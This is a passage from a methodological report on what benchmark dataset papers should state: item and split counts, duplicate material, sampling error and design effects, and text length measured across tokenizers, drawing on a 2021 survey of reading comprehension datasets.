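# What a benchmark dataset paper should report: size, text length, vocabulary, overlap and data format

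## What the figures are for and where the list came from

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of test items, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The people who build one usually publish a paper along with it. Readers of that paper need to know how many items there are, how long the texts are, how many different words occur, how much of the material also appears in other datasets, and what format the files are in. Different authors use "item", "token" and even "passage" to mean different things, so it helps to start from a single real item.

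### One item

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presented a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". A system under test reads the passage and the question and picks a stretch of the passage as its answer. A scoring program compares that stretch with the reference answer.

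A passage, a question and its answer together form one *item*, the unit that receives a score. The same paragraph comes with two more questions (the answers are "graupel" and "within a cloud"), so this one passage gives three items. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) write the task as a = f(p, q) in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, where the system f takes a passage p and a question q and gives an answer a. The text lengths reported in a dataset paper are normally those of p, q and a.

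Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly divided their articles into three parts, called *splits*, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Developers fit a system on the training split and adjust it on the development split. The official score comes from the test split, which the researchers keep private.

Before anyone can measure text, a program called a *tokenizer* has to split it into pieces called *tokens*. The same text can have several correct token counts, depending on the tokenizer. Splitting at the spaces gives the question about precipitation five tokens, including "fall?" with the question mark attached. A tokenizer that separates punctuation gives six. A large language model's tokenizer may split "precipitation" into several pieces, giving an even higher count.

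A *lemma* is the dictionary form of a word. "Falls" in the passage and "fall" in the question are two word forms but one lemma, so the size of this item's vocabulary depends on whether word forms or lemmas are counted.

### The survey behind the list

In *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021) compared 60 English reading comprehension datasets released by the end of 2020. They published the survey in November 2021 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They wrote it for newcomers, people planning a new dataset, and developers who have to match a system to a dataset. They thought developers needed more information than the sizes of the splits, so they also wanted the length of every question, passage and answer, and the vocabulary of each dataset.

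Every dataset turned out to have its own structure and file format. So they wrote code to pull out the questions, the passages and the answers (with the wrong options too, where a dataset was multiple-choice) and ran everything through one tokenizer, that of the open-source library spaCy. Some datasets came already cut into tokens or sentences. These they joined back into running text and cut again, so that all the data went through the same process. For vocabulary they put every token in lower case and counted the distinct lemmas. They call the whole job "painstaking", and their closing advice to future dataset authors follows from it fairly directly. They want a paper to give:

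- the average length of passages, questions and answers;
- the vocabulary size;
- how often each question word ("what", "why", "when" and so on) occurs;
- any overlap with existing datasets;
- the data itself in a consistent format that is easy to process, ideally with an API, an interface through which a program can request it;
- a measured human score, with an explanation of what it means;
- for a new English dataset that looks much like the existing ones, a reason why anyone needs it.

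The number of items is not on the list, presumably because nearly every author gives one already.

Dzendzik and colleagues name three purposes for the basic statistics, one of which is comparison with existing datasets. Rajpurkar and colleagues could compare their 107,785 questions with the 2,640 in MCTest, an earlier dataset of short stories, and conclude from the counts alone that MCTest was too small to train the more expressive statistical models. Comparing passage lengths as well requires a length figure for each dataset, counted in the same way. Reporting is not yet this consistent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how people report AI evaluations, finds that leaderboards, benchmark papers, company blogs and model cards (the short documents that accompany a released model) use incompatible formats and omit fields that a reader would need.

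The figures are also meant to show which methods a dataset suits. A model cannot handle passages longer than its token limit, and *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) mentions choosing a maximum input size as one use for measurements of text. The number of questions matters too, and the 2021 survey treats 100,000 or more as enough to train or fine-tune a deep-learning model. Current models read much longer inputs than those of 2021, so passage length rules out fewer methods than it did, though longer passages still cost more to process.

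The last purpose of the figures is to let readers estimate how much computing a dataset requires. Few papers report this directly. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) audits twelve benchmark papers, eight of them on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. None of the eight reports what it costs to run a model on the benchmark. Readers have to estimate the cost from item counts and text lengths, if the paper gives them.

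A human score needs an explanation of what it measures, which is harder to provide than the score itself. SQuAD's human score of 86.8 measures how closely crowdworkers' answers matched one another in wording. RACE, a dataset of English exams, has two human scores, 73.3% from crowdworkers and 94.5% from the dataset's own authors. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the human figure is the 60% pass mark, so a system that scores 75.3% counts as having beaten people. The last item on the list, a reason why the dataset should exist, makes sense after 60 datasets, 23 of which take passages from Wikipedia. Both items call for judgement and argument. This report covers the other items, which an author can count or a program can check.

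Some items on a list drawn from reading comprehension do not apply to every newer benchmark. For example, a benchmark for agents that repair software has no passages in the SQuAD sense. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI systems that do research, recommends that authors report the task and the claim they want to support, the inputs and the data version, the scoring, and the sample and unit over which they average. The data version and the unit of averaging are worth adding to the 2021 list for any task.

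### Reporting well and being good

Medicine has had such lists for much longer. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, revised the checklist for reports of randomised trials. They put a draft to 317 people in the first round of a survey, discussed the results at a meeting of 30 invited experts, and ended with 30 items. The dataset list comes from three researchers and the trouble they had with 60 datasets. Their experience is good evidence of what information readers find missing, but much weaker evidence that the field agrees on the remedy. The list is also not a standard in the formal sense. Aufrant (2022), in *Is NLP Ready for Standardization?*, reserves that word for documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where experts decide by consensus, and argues that natural language processing relies mostly on habits that everyone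 happens to share.

Still, both lists are *reporting standards*, which set out the facts a paper must state but not how good the trial or dataset has to be. *A tutorial on methodological studies* gives the example of a trial in which everyone knows who received the real treatment, which risks a biased result. If the investigators write that they blinded nobody, they have reported adequately, but this does not reduce the risk of bias.

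A paper can meet a reporting standard even if its benchmark is poor. If 60 of a benchmark's 500 questions are duplicates, a paper that gives both numbers meets the standard, and readers can see the problem. To judge the benchmark itself, readers need a quality standard, such as the 46 criteria that *BetterBench* (2024) derives from expert interviews and the literature.

In *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) object to turning reporting checklists into scores in health research. One assessor may call a paper well reported if it covers 70% of the items while another requires 80%, and two papers with the same percentage may have left out quite different things. Logullo and colleagues argue that because the items are a minimum, papers should be expected to report all of them.

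### Counts and prose documentation

Two well-known proposals for documenting data address mostly different topics. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for dataset creators to answer in prose, from the motivation for the dataset to its maintenance, including who funded it and whether the people in the data consented. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a statement about the language in a dataset. The statement explains why the curators chose these texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. The long form goes in the paper that introduces the dataset, and later papers that use the data include a summary of 60 to 100 words and a pointer to the long form.

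No script could work out most of these answers from the files, and Gebru and colleagues would not want one to try. Their datasheet exists largely to make creators stop and think, which automation would defeat. They add that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. (Others have automated descriptions anyway. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, have language models write them from papers and repositories, with a separate step that checks the facts.)

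Counts are what Mitchell and colleagues call data measurements, quantities calculated from the data itself in units such as characters, words or sentences. A script should produce them, and anyone with the same files and counting rule can check the result.

The two kinds of documentation overlap somewhat. Gebru and colleagues ask for the number of instances, the recommended splits and any redundancies, but their questions about composition leave out text length and vocabulary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, deliberately combines both kinds in its template, which McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. The template has prose on social impact and a technical part with fields, splits and example records. Conference checklists now cover some of both, and Croissant, a metadata format from the consortium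 MLCommons, describes files and fields in a form that programs can read. Leaving all the counts to documents like these seems risky in practice, because *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) finds public documentation fullest on uses and motivation and thin on composition, which is where counts belong.

### Can readers not count for themselves?

If anyone with the files can compute the figures, authors could use the space for something else. Dzendzik and colleagues came close to testing this, since they set out to compute everything themselves wherever they could get the data.

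They could not do it for 15 of the 60 datasets. For 11 of these, including SQuAD, they had no access to the test set, on which systems are officially scored, so they used only the training and development splits. For three others, they took figures from papers. The last, Who Did What, draws on Gigaword, a news archive for which they had no licence. They measured the dataset's questions and answers, left the passage length blank and copied the vocabulary size from the original paper.

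SQuAD shows how such a gap can affect later figures. Rajpurkar and colleagues count 536 articles and 23,215 paragraphs. The survey has 490 articles and 20,963 paragraphs, 9% and 10% fewer, which is about what one would expect without the test set. But it gives 108,000 questions, evidently the total for all three splits. Dividing that by the survey's paragraph count gives more than five questions per paragraph, although the crowdworkers were told to write five at most. With the original totals, the average is 4.6. Neither team miscounted, but the survey's paragraph and question counts cover different splits, which a reader who has only its tables could easily miss.

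Even with complete data, the survey had to decide what counted as a passage. A question in HotpotQA rests on facts from several Wikipedia texts, and the survey joined all the supporting facts into one passage. MS MARCO also supplies several texts per question, but there the survey counted each text separately, which gave about ten million passages for a dataset it lists at 100,000 questions. For ShARC, where a user asks about official rules, it joined the rule text, the user's scenario and the follow-up questions with their answers. The survey explains these choices in an appendix, and each is defensible. But joining texts gives a higher average passage length than counting them separately, and a dataset's creators are best placed to say which version matches what a system reads.

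For the public splits, a single surveyor using one tokenizer can produce a consistent table, whereas figures from sixty teams using sixty tokenizers can't be compared. A figure reported without its method is therefore worth little. Mitchell and colleagues want anyone who publishes a measurement to give its definition and assumptions up front. They also point out that measurements which depend on an outside model are directly comparable only when the model is the same, and this is equally true of tokenizers. A paper can solve the problem in a sentence or two by stating the tokenizer and its version, the splits covered, and the rule for what counts as a passage. A surveyor can then repeat the procedure on the public files and, if the results agree with the paper's figures, has some reason to believe the figure for the test set as well.

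## Counting items, splits and repeated material

The number of items in a dataset can be a poor measure of how much evidence a score rests on, though readers tend to use it that way. Dzendzik and colleagues analysed about 6.77 million questions from the datasets in their survey and found only 4.48 million distinct ones. In bAbI, a set of 40,000 computer-generated questions about very short stories, "Where is Daniel?" occurs 2,007 times, or about 5% of the total. This repetition is not a mistake, because the stories differ, but a reader who sees only the total would hardly guess it.

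Passages repeat far more. SQuAD's public splits hold 98,160 questions, which makes nearly five per paragraph and about 200 per article.

Totals for the same dataset can also come from different versions of it. The survey lists 100,000 questions for MS MARCO, but 1,009,035 in its table of question words, presumably from a later release. Using the larger figure reduces the number of passages per question from a hundred to about ten.

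### What to count

All counts should come from the files as released, after the last filter has run, and separately for each split. The total says little about precision, since the official score comes from the test items alone. When Zeng and colleagues compared 57 reading comprehension tasks, they tabulated the training, development and test sizes next to each total. For each split, a script should report:

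- the number of items;
- the number of distinct questions, after a stated clean-up such as lower-casing and collapsing spaces;
- the number of distinct passages, and of the source documents they come from;
- the number of distinct pairs of passage and question, and of distinct complete items;
- the number of answer options, and how often each label or option position is the right answer;
- the number of items removed, with the reason.

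If there are fewer distinct items than items, some are exact copies and count double in every score. If a pair of passage and question recurs in items that are not exact copies, then the options or the reference answers differ, and someone should look at them. New options may be deliberate, but two contradictory reference answers are an annotation error. (Copies that cross from the training split into the test split are a worse problem, and belong with the overlap figures.)

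A paper can report the counts for a test split in very little space, as in this invented example: "The test split has 10,000 questions (9,640 distinct) on 500 passages from 120 articles. Each question has four options, and the right answer is A 2,480 times, B 2,530 times, C 2,510 times and D 2,480 times. We removed 212 of 10,212 drafted items, 150 as exact duplicates and 62 because annotators disagreed on the answer."

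Label frequencies show what a program could score without reading the questions. If "yes" is the right answer to 620 of 1,000 yes/no questions, a program that always answers "yes" scores 62%, and a model at 65% is barely better. A paper should also report the number of items in each subject category, because a score based on only a few items means almost nothing. FrontierMath, for example, spreads around 300 mathematics problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

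A paper should give a reason for removing items, because removals can change results. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents make existing code run faster, has 498 tasks. For one analysis in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) kept only the 430 tasks on which a human expert had achieved at least a 1.2-fold speedup. On one excluded task, the expert had made the code only 0.1% faster, and that task alone would have held a third of the total score under an uncapped version of their scoring rule. Reporting how much a removal changes the results also helps. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) dropped two of 50 coding tasks that not every run had covered. They report that this moved individual scores by at most 2.33 points and reversed no ranking.

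### Tasks, attempts and tests

In a benchmark for coding agents, an item is usually a *task*. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a real issue from a GitHub repository and writes a patch, and the repository's tests check whether the patch works. The 500 tasks come from far fewer repositories, so a repository is roughly equivalent to a source document. Authors should also count repositories and environments (the software set-ups in which an agent works), since tasks that share one may fail together.

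A benchmark paper should also report the number of tests, though their strength matters more. Dong and colleagues used verdicts from a stricter set of tests for the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, and these tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's patches that had passed the original tests. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not reduce this error.

An easy mistake is to count attempts as tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a result over "267 tasks" for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark has 89 tasks, a third of that number, so the company evidently ran each one three times. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), whose data contain 200 recorded attempts at 73 tasks, handles this better by warning that the effective sample is smaller than the number of rows.

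Attempts can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability, and researchers have to decide how to count them. In the Vals AI test, a safeguard sometimes handed the work to another model. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) excludes eight of 74 runs on Terminal-Bench 3 because the testing software failed. Eight of the remaining 66 runs passed, a pass rate of 12%, compared with 11% if all 74 are counted. On another benchmark, the paper counts a task as failed for both models because the researchers lacked the necessary GPU. Excluding such attempts and counting them as failures are both defensible, and readers who know the counts can recalculate the score either way.

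Readers can do more with a list of which items each system solved than with a total. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, had to exclude ten of 22 submissions to SWE-bench's multimodal split because these recorded only how many tasks the agent had solved.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the items in a benchmark are a random sample from a much larger set of possible items, which is the assumption that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from. Another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. If each item is simply right or wrong, p is the accuracy and n the number of items, then

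standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Multiplying the standard error of an accuracy score by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval. At 80% accuracy on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, and the margin is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. With 20 times as many items (10,000), the margin falls to 0.8 points, which makes the score only about four and a half times as precise.

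Most people run a coding benchmark to learn how an agent will do on issues beyond these 500. For that purpose, the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger set, and the score has sampling error. Without the assumption of a larger set, the score has no sampling error and, as Kotawala (2026) acknowledges in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, there is nothing to test.

The formula is unreliable on small test sets. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, a model before extra training solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. With p = 0 the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never solve any such task. The same model solved one of 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, for which the formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which contains every accuracy that could plausibly have produced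 the observed count. It runs from 0% to 5.5% in the first case and from 1% to 24% in the second. The problem is less obvious at 100 items, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations the formula's 95% intervals still contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A Bayesian interval works about as well as Wilson's, and both take a few lines of Python.

Running each item several times averages out a model's own randomness, but not the luck in which items were picked. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that reported gains of two to three points may be noise. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per item halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. A paper should therefore state the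 number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately.

### Questions that share a passage

The formula also assumes that items are independent. Questions on one passage are not, because a system that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. The *design effect* measures the loss of precision:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions per passage and r is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of score variation that lies between passages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish, a survey statistician working in the 1960s. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate.

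The invented test split above has 10,000 questions on 500 passages, so m is 20. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the effective sample is about 3,450 questions. At 80% accuracy, the margin is 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 if all 10,000 questions were independent. If r were 1, the 20 questions on each passage would count as one, and the effective sample would be 500.

Is 0.1 a realistic value? Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column below follows from his ratios.

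| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error grows by a factor of | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (English exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

For RACE-H, r is close to 0.1, while the implied value for DROP is about 0.5. DROP therefore has a much smaller effective sample than RACE-H, despite having nearly three times as many questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is a more extreme case, with about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule and an average r of 0.896. This reduces its effective sample to about 130 and widens the margin from 1.2 points to 7.5.

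Even a small correlation matters if the clusters are large. With 200 questions per article, as in SQuAD, r = 0.01 between questions on the same article gives a design effect of about 3. The correlation also depends on which models one compares. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, as clusters. The design effect for the difference between two neighbouring models had a median of 1.88, but it reached 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mostly from a few subjects. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) notes that a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one experiment, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

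For dataset authors, I would draw a fairly modest conclusion from this.

A dataset paper needs to report only the number of clusters, provided that every record includes a passage identifier. Readers can then calculate the error for their own comparison. Miller's clustered standard error does not require an assumed value of r, because it uses the scores of every pair of questions that share a passage. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes it, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

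### The gaps that current benchmarks can resolve

Two systems that attempt the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. Items that both solve or both fail don't favour either system, so McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the items on which they disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements would then all favour one system or the other 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. A significant difference therefore requires a gap of at least six items, or 6/n on a benchmark of n items. Srinivasan and Menzies use this as a minimum for agent benchmarks.

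The table applies both formulas to benchmarks that researchers used in 2026, assuming one attempt per item. The margins are approximate for the smallest sets.

| Benchmark | Type of item | Items | Margin at 80% accuracy (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | coding task | 20 | ±17.5 | 30.0 |
| AssistantBench | tool-use task | 33 | ±13.6 | 18.2 |
| TAU-bench Airline | tool-use task | 50 | ±11.1 | 12.0 |
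| Terminal-Bench 4 | terminal task | 66 | ±9.7 | 9.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | terminal task | 89 | ±8.3 | 6.7 |
| GAIA | tool-use task | 165 | ±6.1 | 3.6 |
| USACO | programming problem | 307 | ±4.5 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GitHub issue | 500 | ±3.5 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | coding task | 731 | ±2.9 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam question | 12,032 | ±0.7 | 0.05 |

The last column is a best case, in which every disagreement favours the same system. In practice the gap has to be much larger. Dong and colleagues estimate that testing all pairs of leading agents together on SWE-bench Verified detects a difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time. The largest gap between neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten was 1.4 points.

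Published scores often differ by less than the floor. In a June 2026 table from R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they score 88.0% and 84.3%, a difference of only about three tasks out of 89. Claude Opus 4.8, at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, really is behind both, because a gap of more than six points at that level is well outside the error even without pairing.

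Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions, under assumptions he calls reasonable, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. Of the benchmarks in the table, only MMLU-Pro is that large. Agent tasks are expensive to build and run, so 1,000 may be too many to require, and adding more tasks of the same kind may not settle a close ranking. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the other 164. For a typical pair of agents next to each other in the ranking, they estimate that finding a significant difference would take roughly 26,000 tasks of the present kind. About 900 could be enough if the tasks on which the two agents differed favoured one of them more clearly.

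Finer scoring can also help a benchmark with few items distinguish between models. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests, and its contest scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues reduced the same runs to pass or fail against the median human, all ten models tied.

This arithmetic requires the item count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares models on fourteen benchmarks but gives no item counts beside the scores. It marks one test set as "partial" and notes that each lab's scores on another come from different tasks, which rules out a paired comparison between labs. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) prints a margin of error of about six points beside every score on the company's own coding benchmark. Readers can therefore see that the difference between 65.5% and 45.3% is real, while the difference between 41.5% and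 41.3% could be due to chance.

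## Measuring how long the texts are

BoolQ and Natural Questions both take their questions from web searches and their passages from Wikipedia, and they share about 3,000 questions. Yet Dzendzik and colleagues give an average passage length of 109 tokens for BoolQ and 7,312 for Natural Questions. BoolQ supplies a short extract from a page, while the figure for Natural Questions evidently covers whole pages. A paper that reports a length therefore has to state which text it measured, in which unit, and what it averaged over.

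### The procedure

As with item counts, the script should read the released files and keep the splits apart. In each split it should measure:

- the instructions that all items share, if the benchmark has a fixed wording;
- the passage;
- the question;
- the answer options, with right and wrong ones kept apart;
- the reference answer, if the system has to write or extract its own;
- the full input, assembled exactly as a system receives it.

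For every field, the paper should give the mean, the median, the standard deviation, the 95th percentile (the length that 95% of the texts do not exceed) and the maximum. This is what the result could look like for the invented test split of the previous section, with 10,000 four-option questions on 500 passages:

| Field | Texts | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
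| Instructions and option labels | 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Passage, averaged over passages | 500 | 412 | 318 | 385 | 1,050 | 4,870 |
| Passage, averaged over questions | 10,000 | 455 | 350 | 410 | 1,180 | 4,870 |
| Question | 10,000 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| Right option | 10,000 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 38 |
| Wrong options | 30,000 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 41 |
| Full input | 10,000 | 553 | 447 | 411 | 1,279 | 4,981 |

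The table needs a note such as "Lengths are in o200k_base tokens (tiktoken 0.12.0), without special tokens or a chat template." Special tokens are markers that a tokenizer adds, for example at the start of a text, and a chat template is the standard text added around a message to a chatbot.

Readers can check the mean length of the full input by adding the means of its parts, since 60 + 455 + 13 + 7 + 3 × 6 = 553. The sum may be off by a few tokens if the tokenizer merges characters where two fields meet. Medians and percentiles don't add up like this, so readers can't calculate the 95th percentile of the full input from the rows above it.

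Some published tables come close to this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports the length of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, in both characters and Qwen3 tokens. It leaves out the instructions because they are the same for every item and easy to change. It also measures the rubrics, the criteria for judging an answer, which average 672 tokens per item compared with 153 for the prompt. If a language model does the grading, it has to read the rubrics too, so their length should have its own row. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of Greek exam questions, names its tokenizer and explains that it joined the answer options with a single space before counting, which is enough detail for anyone to reproduce the figure.

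### Characters, words and tokens

A character count does not depend on a tokenizer, so authors can compare a figure from 2016 with one from 2026. They still have to state what they count as a character. Python counts Unicode code points, while file sizes are in bytes. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) points out that a character takes one byte in plain English text, two or three in Arabic or Hindi, and three or four in Chinese. An accented letter can also be one code point or two (the letter plus a separate accent), so authors should convert all text to a single form before counting. NFC, the Unicode form that joins letter and accent where possible, is a reasonable default.

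Words are easier to picture, but splitting text at spaces works only in languages that put spaces between words. Chinese doesn't use spaces, and Thai uses them between phrases. Even in English, the count depends on how the rule treats punctuation, such as whether "fall?" in the SQuAD question is one word or a word plus a separate question mark. A table of word counts should therefore include the rule used to split the text.

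The number of tokens a model's own tokenizer produces determines what a run costs and whether a text fits into the model's input. Gubler counted an average of 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German with OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer. But these counts change with the model, and a tokenizer may be out of use within a few years.

It seems sensible to report text length in both characters and tokens, using one named public tokenizer. The character count stays valid when the tokenizer goes out of use, and the token count gives a rough idea of the cost of running the benchmark. For an English dataset, a paper can add word counts in another column for convenience.

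### How far tokenizers disagree

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that translators had put into 200 languages and ran them through 17 tokenizers. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the same content took about 1.6 times as many tokens in Italian as in English, three times as many in Arabic, and 15 times as many in Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" is written with a consonant and three marks, which makes four code points and nine tokens, while English "you" is a single token. Lengths in different languages are not strictly comparable in any unit, since some pairs of languages still differed by more than a factor of four when measured in characters or bytes.

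Newer tokenizers are often much better than GPT-4's. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, while its successor, which OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, uses 1.57 times as many. But the ratio for Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

The next table, from *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026), gives token counts relative to English for tokenizers in use in 2026. The texts are professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences.

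| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3/V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Claude 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – |

Part of the difference comes from the translations, because the French sentences have 1.18 times as many characters as the English ones, whatever the tokenizer. Tekken also uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character in French as in English, so its overall token ratio is 1.18 × 1.11 = 1.31. For Llama 3, the tokens-per-character ratio is 1.33. Serval states that this arithmetic does not explain why the counts differ.

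Token counts also depend on the script. Arimbur and colleagues compared 10,000 Hindi strings from Wikipedia in Hindi script with the same strings in Latin letters. The Latin version needed 60% fewer tokens on GPT-4's tokenizer, but 76% more on Sarvam-1, a tokenizer for Indian languages. A multilingual benchmark should therefore report lengths for each language and script, since a pooled average depends heavily on which languages have the most items.

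For English, the choice of tokenizer used to make little difference. Gubler finds that even GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, comes within about 10% of current ones, and of the nine that Arimbur and colleagues tested, all but Claude's are within 4% of one another. Serval counted between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens for the English news sentences with the other tokenizers, and 84,000 with the one that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share. A dataset that has one million English tokens with most tokenizers therefore has nearly 1.6 million for these models.

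A paper that reports length in tokens should name the exact model version, not just the model family, because the tokenizer can change between versions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it told developers that the new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same input.

Claude's tokenizer is not public, so Serval had to send each sentence to Anthropic's counting service, which includes the message wrapping in its count. To measure the wrapping, Serval submitted seven different texts repeated once, twice and three times, and found that it added seven tokens. An earlier draft had subtracted eight, which undercounted the total for the 1,997 sentences by more than 2%. Failing to subtract the wrapping would roughly triple the count for a reference answer of three or four tokens.

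The choice of tokenizer can also affect which items a model is tested on. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, but leaves out items above 128,000 tokens. It measures length with each model's own tokenizer, so the remaining items differ slightly between models. A paper could make the comparison fair by selecting the items once, with one named tokenizer, and publishing the list.

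### Why a mean is not enough

Suppose a dataset has ten passages of 80, 90, 100, 105, 110, 120, 125, 140, 150 and 4,000 tokens. The mean is 502, although no passage is close to that length. The median is 115, which is within 35 tokens of nine of the ten. The standard deviation is about 1,170, more than twice the mean, which is a sign that the lengths are unusually distributed.

With so few texts, the 95th percentile depends on how the software calculates it. NumPy's default method interpolates between the two longest passages and gives 2,268, while the nearest-rank method gives 4,000. With thousands of texts, the two methods usually give similar results. For a very small split, it's better to list every length.

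Real datasets show the same skew in a milder form. HealthBench prompts have a median of 65 tokens, a mean of 153 and a maximum of 2,394. The survey gives one average passage length for most of its 60 datasets. These averages have a median of 329 tokens and a mean of 1,250, and seven outliers account for the gap. A developer who took 1,250 tokens as typical would overestimate the passage length in most of the datasets.

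The table should include the mean text length in tokens, because multiplying it by the number of texts gives the total number of tokens, the starting point for any cost estimate. The median better describes a typical text, and the upper end of the distribution shows how many texts fit within a model's input limit.

*CirrusBench* (2026), a benchmark built from customer requests to a cloud service, reports more about text length than most. Its inputs have a mean of 11,461 tokens and a median of 9,777, a quarter are longer than about 14,857, and the longest has 37,054. These figures show that at least one input will not fit in a model limited to 32,000 tokens, but not whether it is only one or several percent of them. A 95th percentile would have narrowed this down. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) reports a mean of 14.3 words for its film-review sentences, a 95th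 percentile of 33 and a maximum of 61.

A mean can also mix two kinds of text. In most of the survey's datasets, the average answer has fewer than 8 tokens, but in Natural Questions it has 164. The survey used short answers where Natural Questions had them and long answers for the other questions, so the average probably describes neither kind. If a field contains two clearly different kinds of text, a paper should give each its own row and count.

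### What the average runs over

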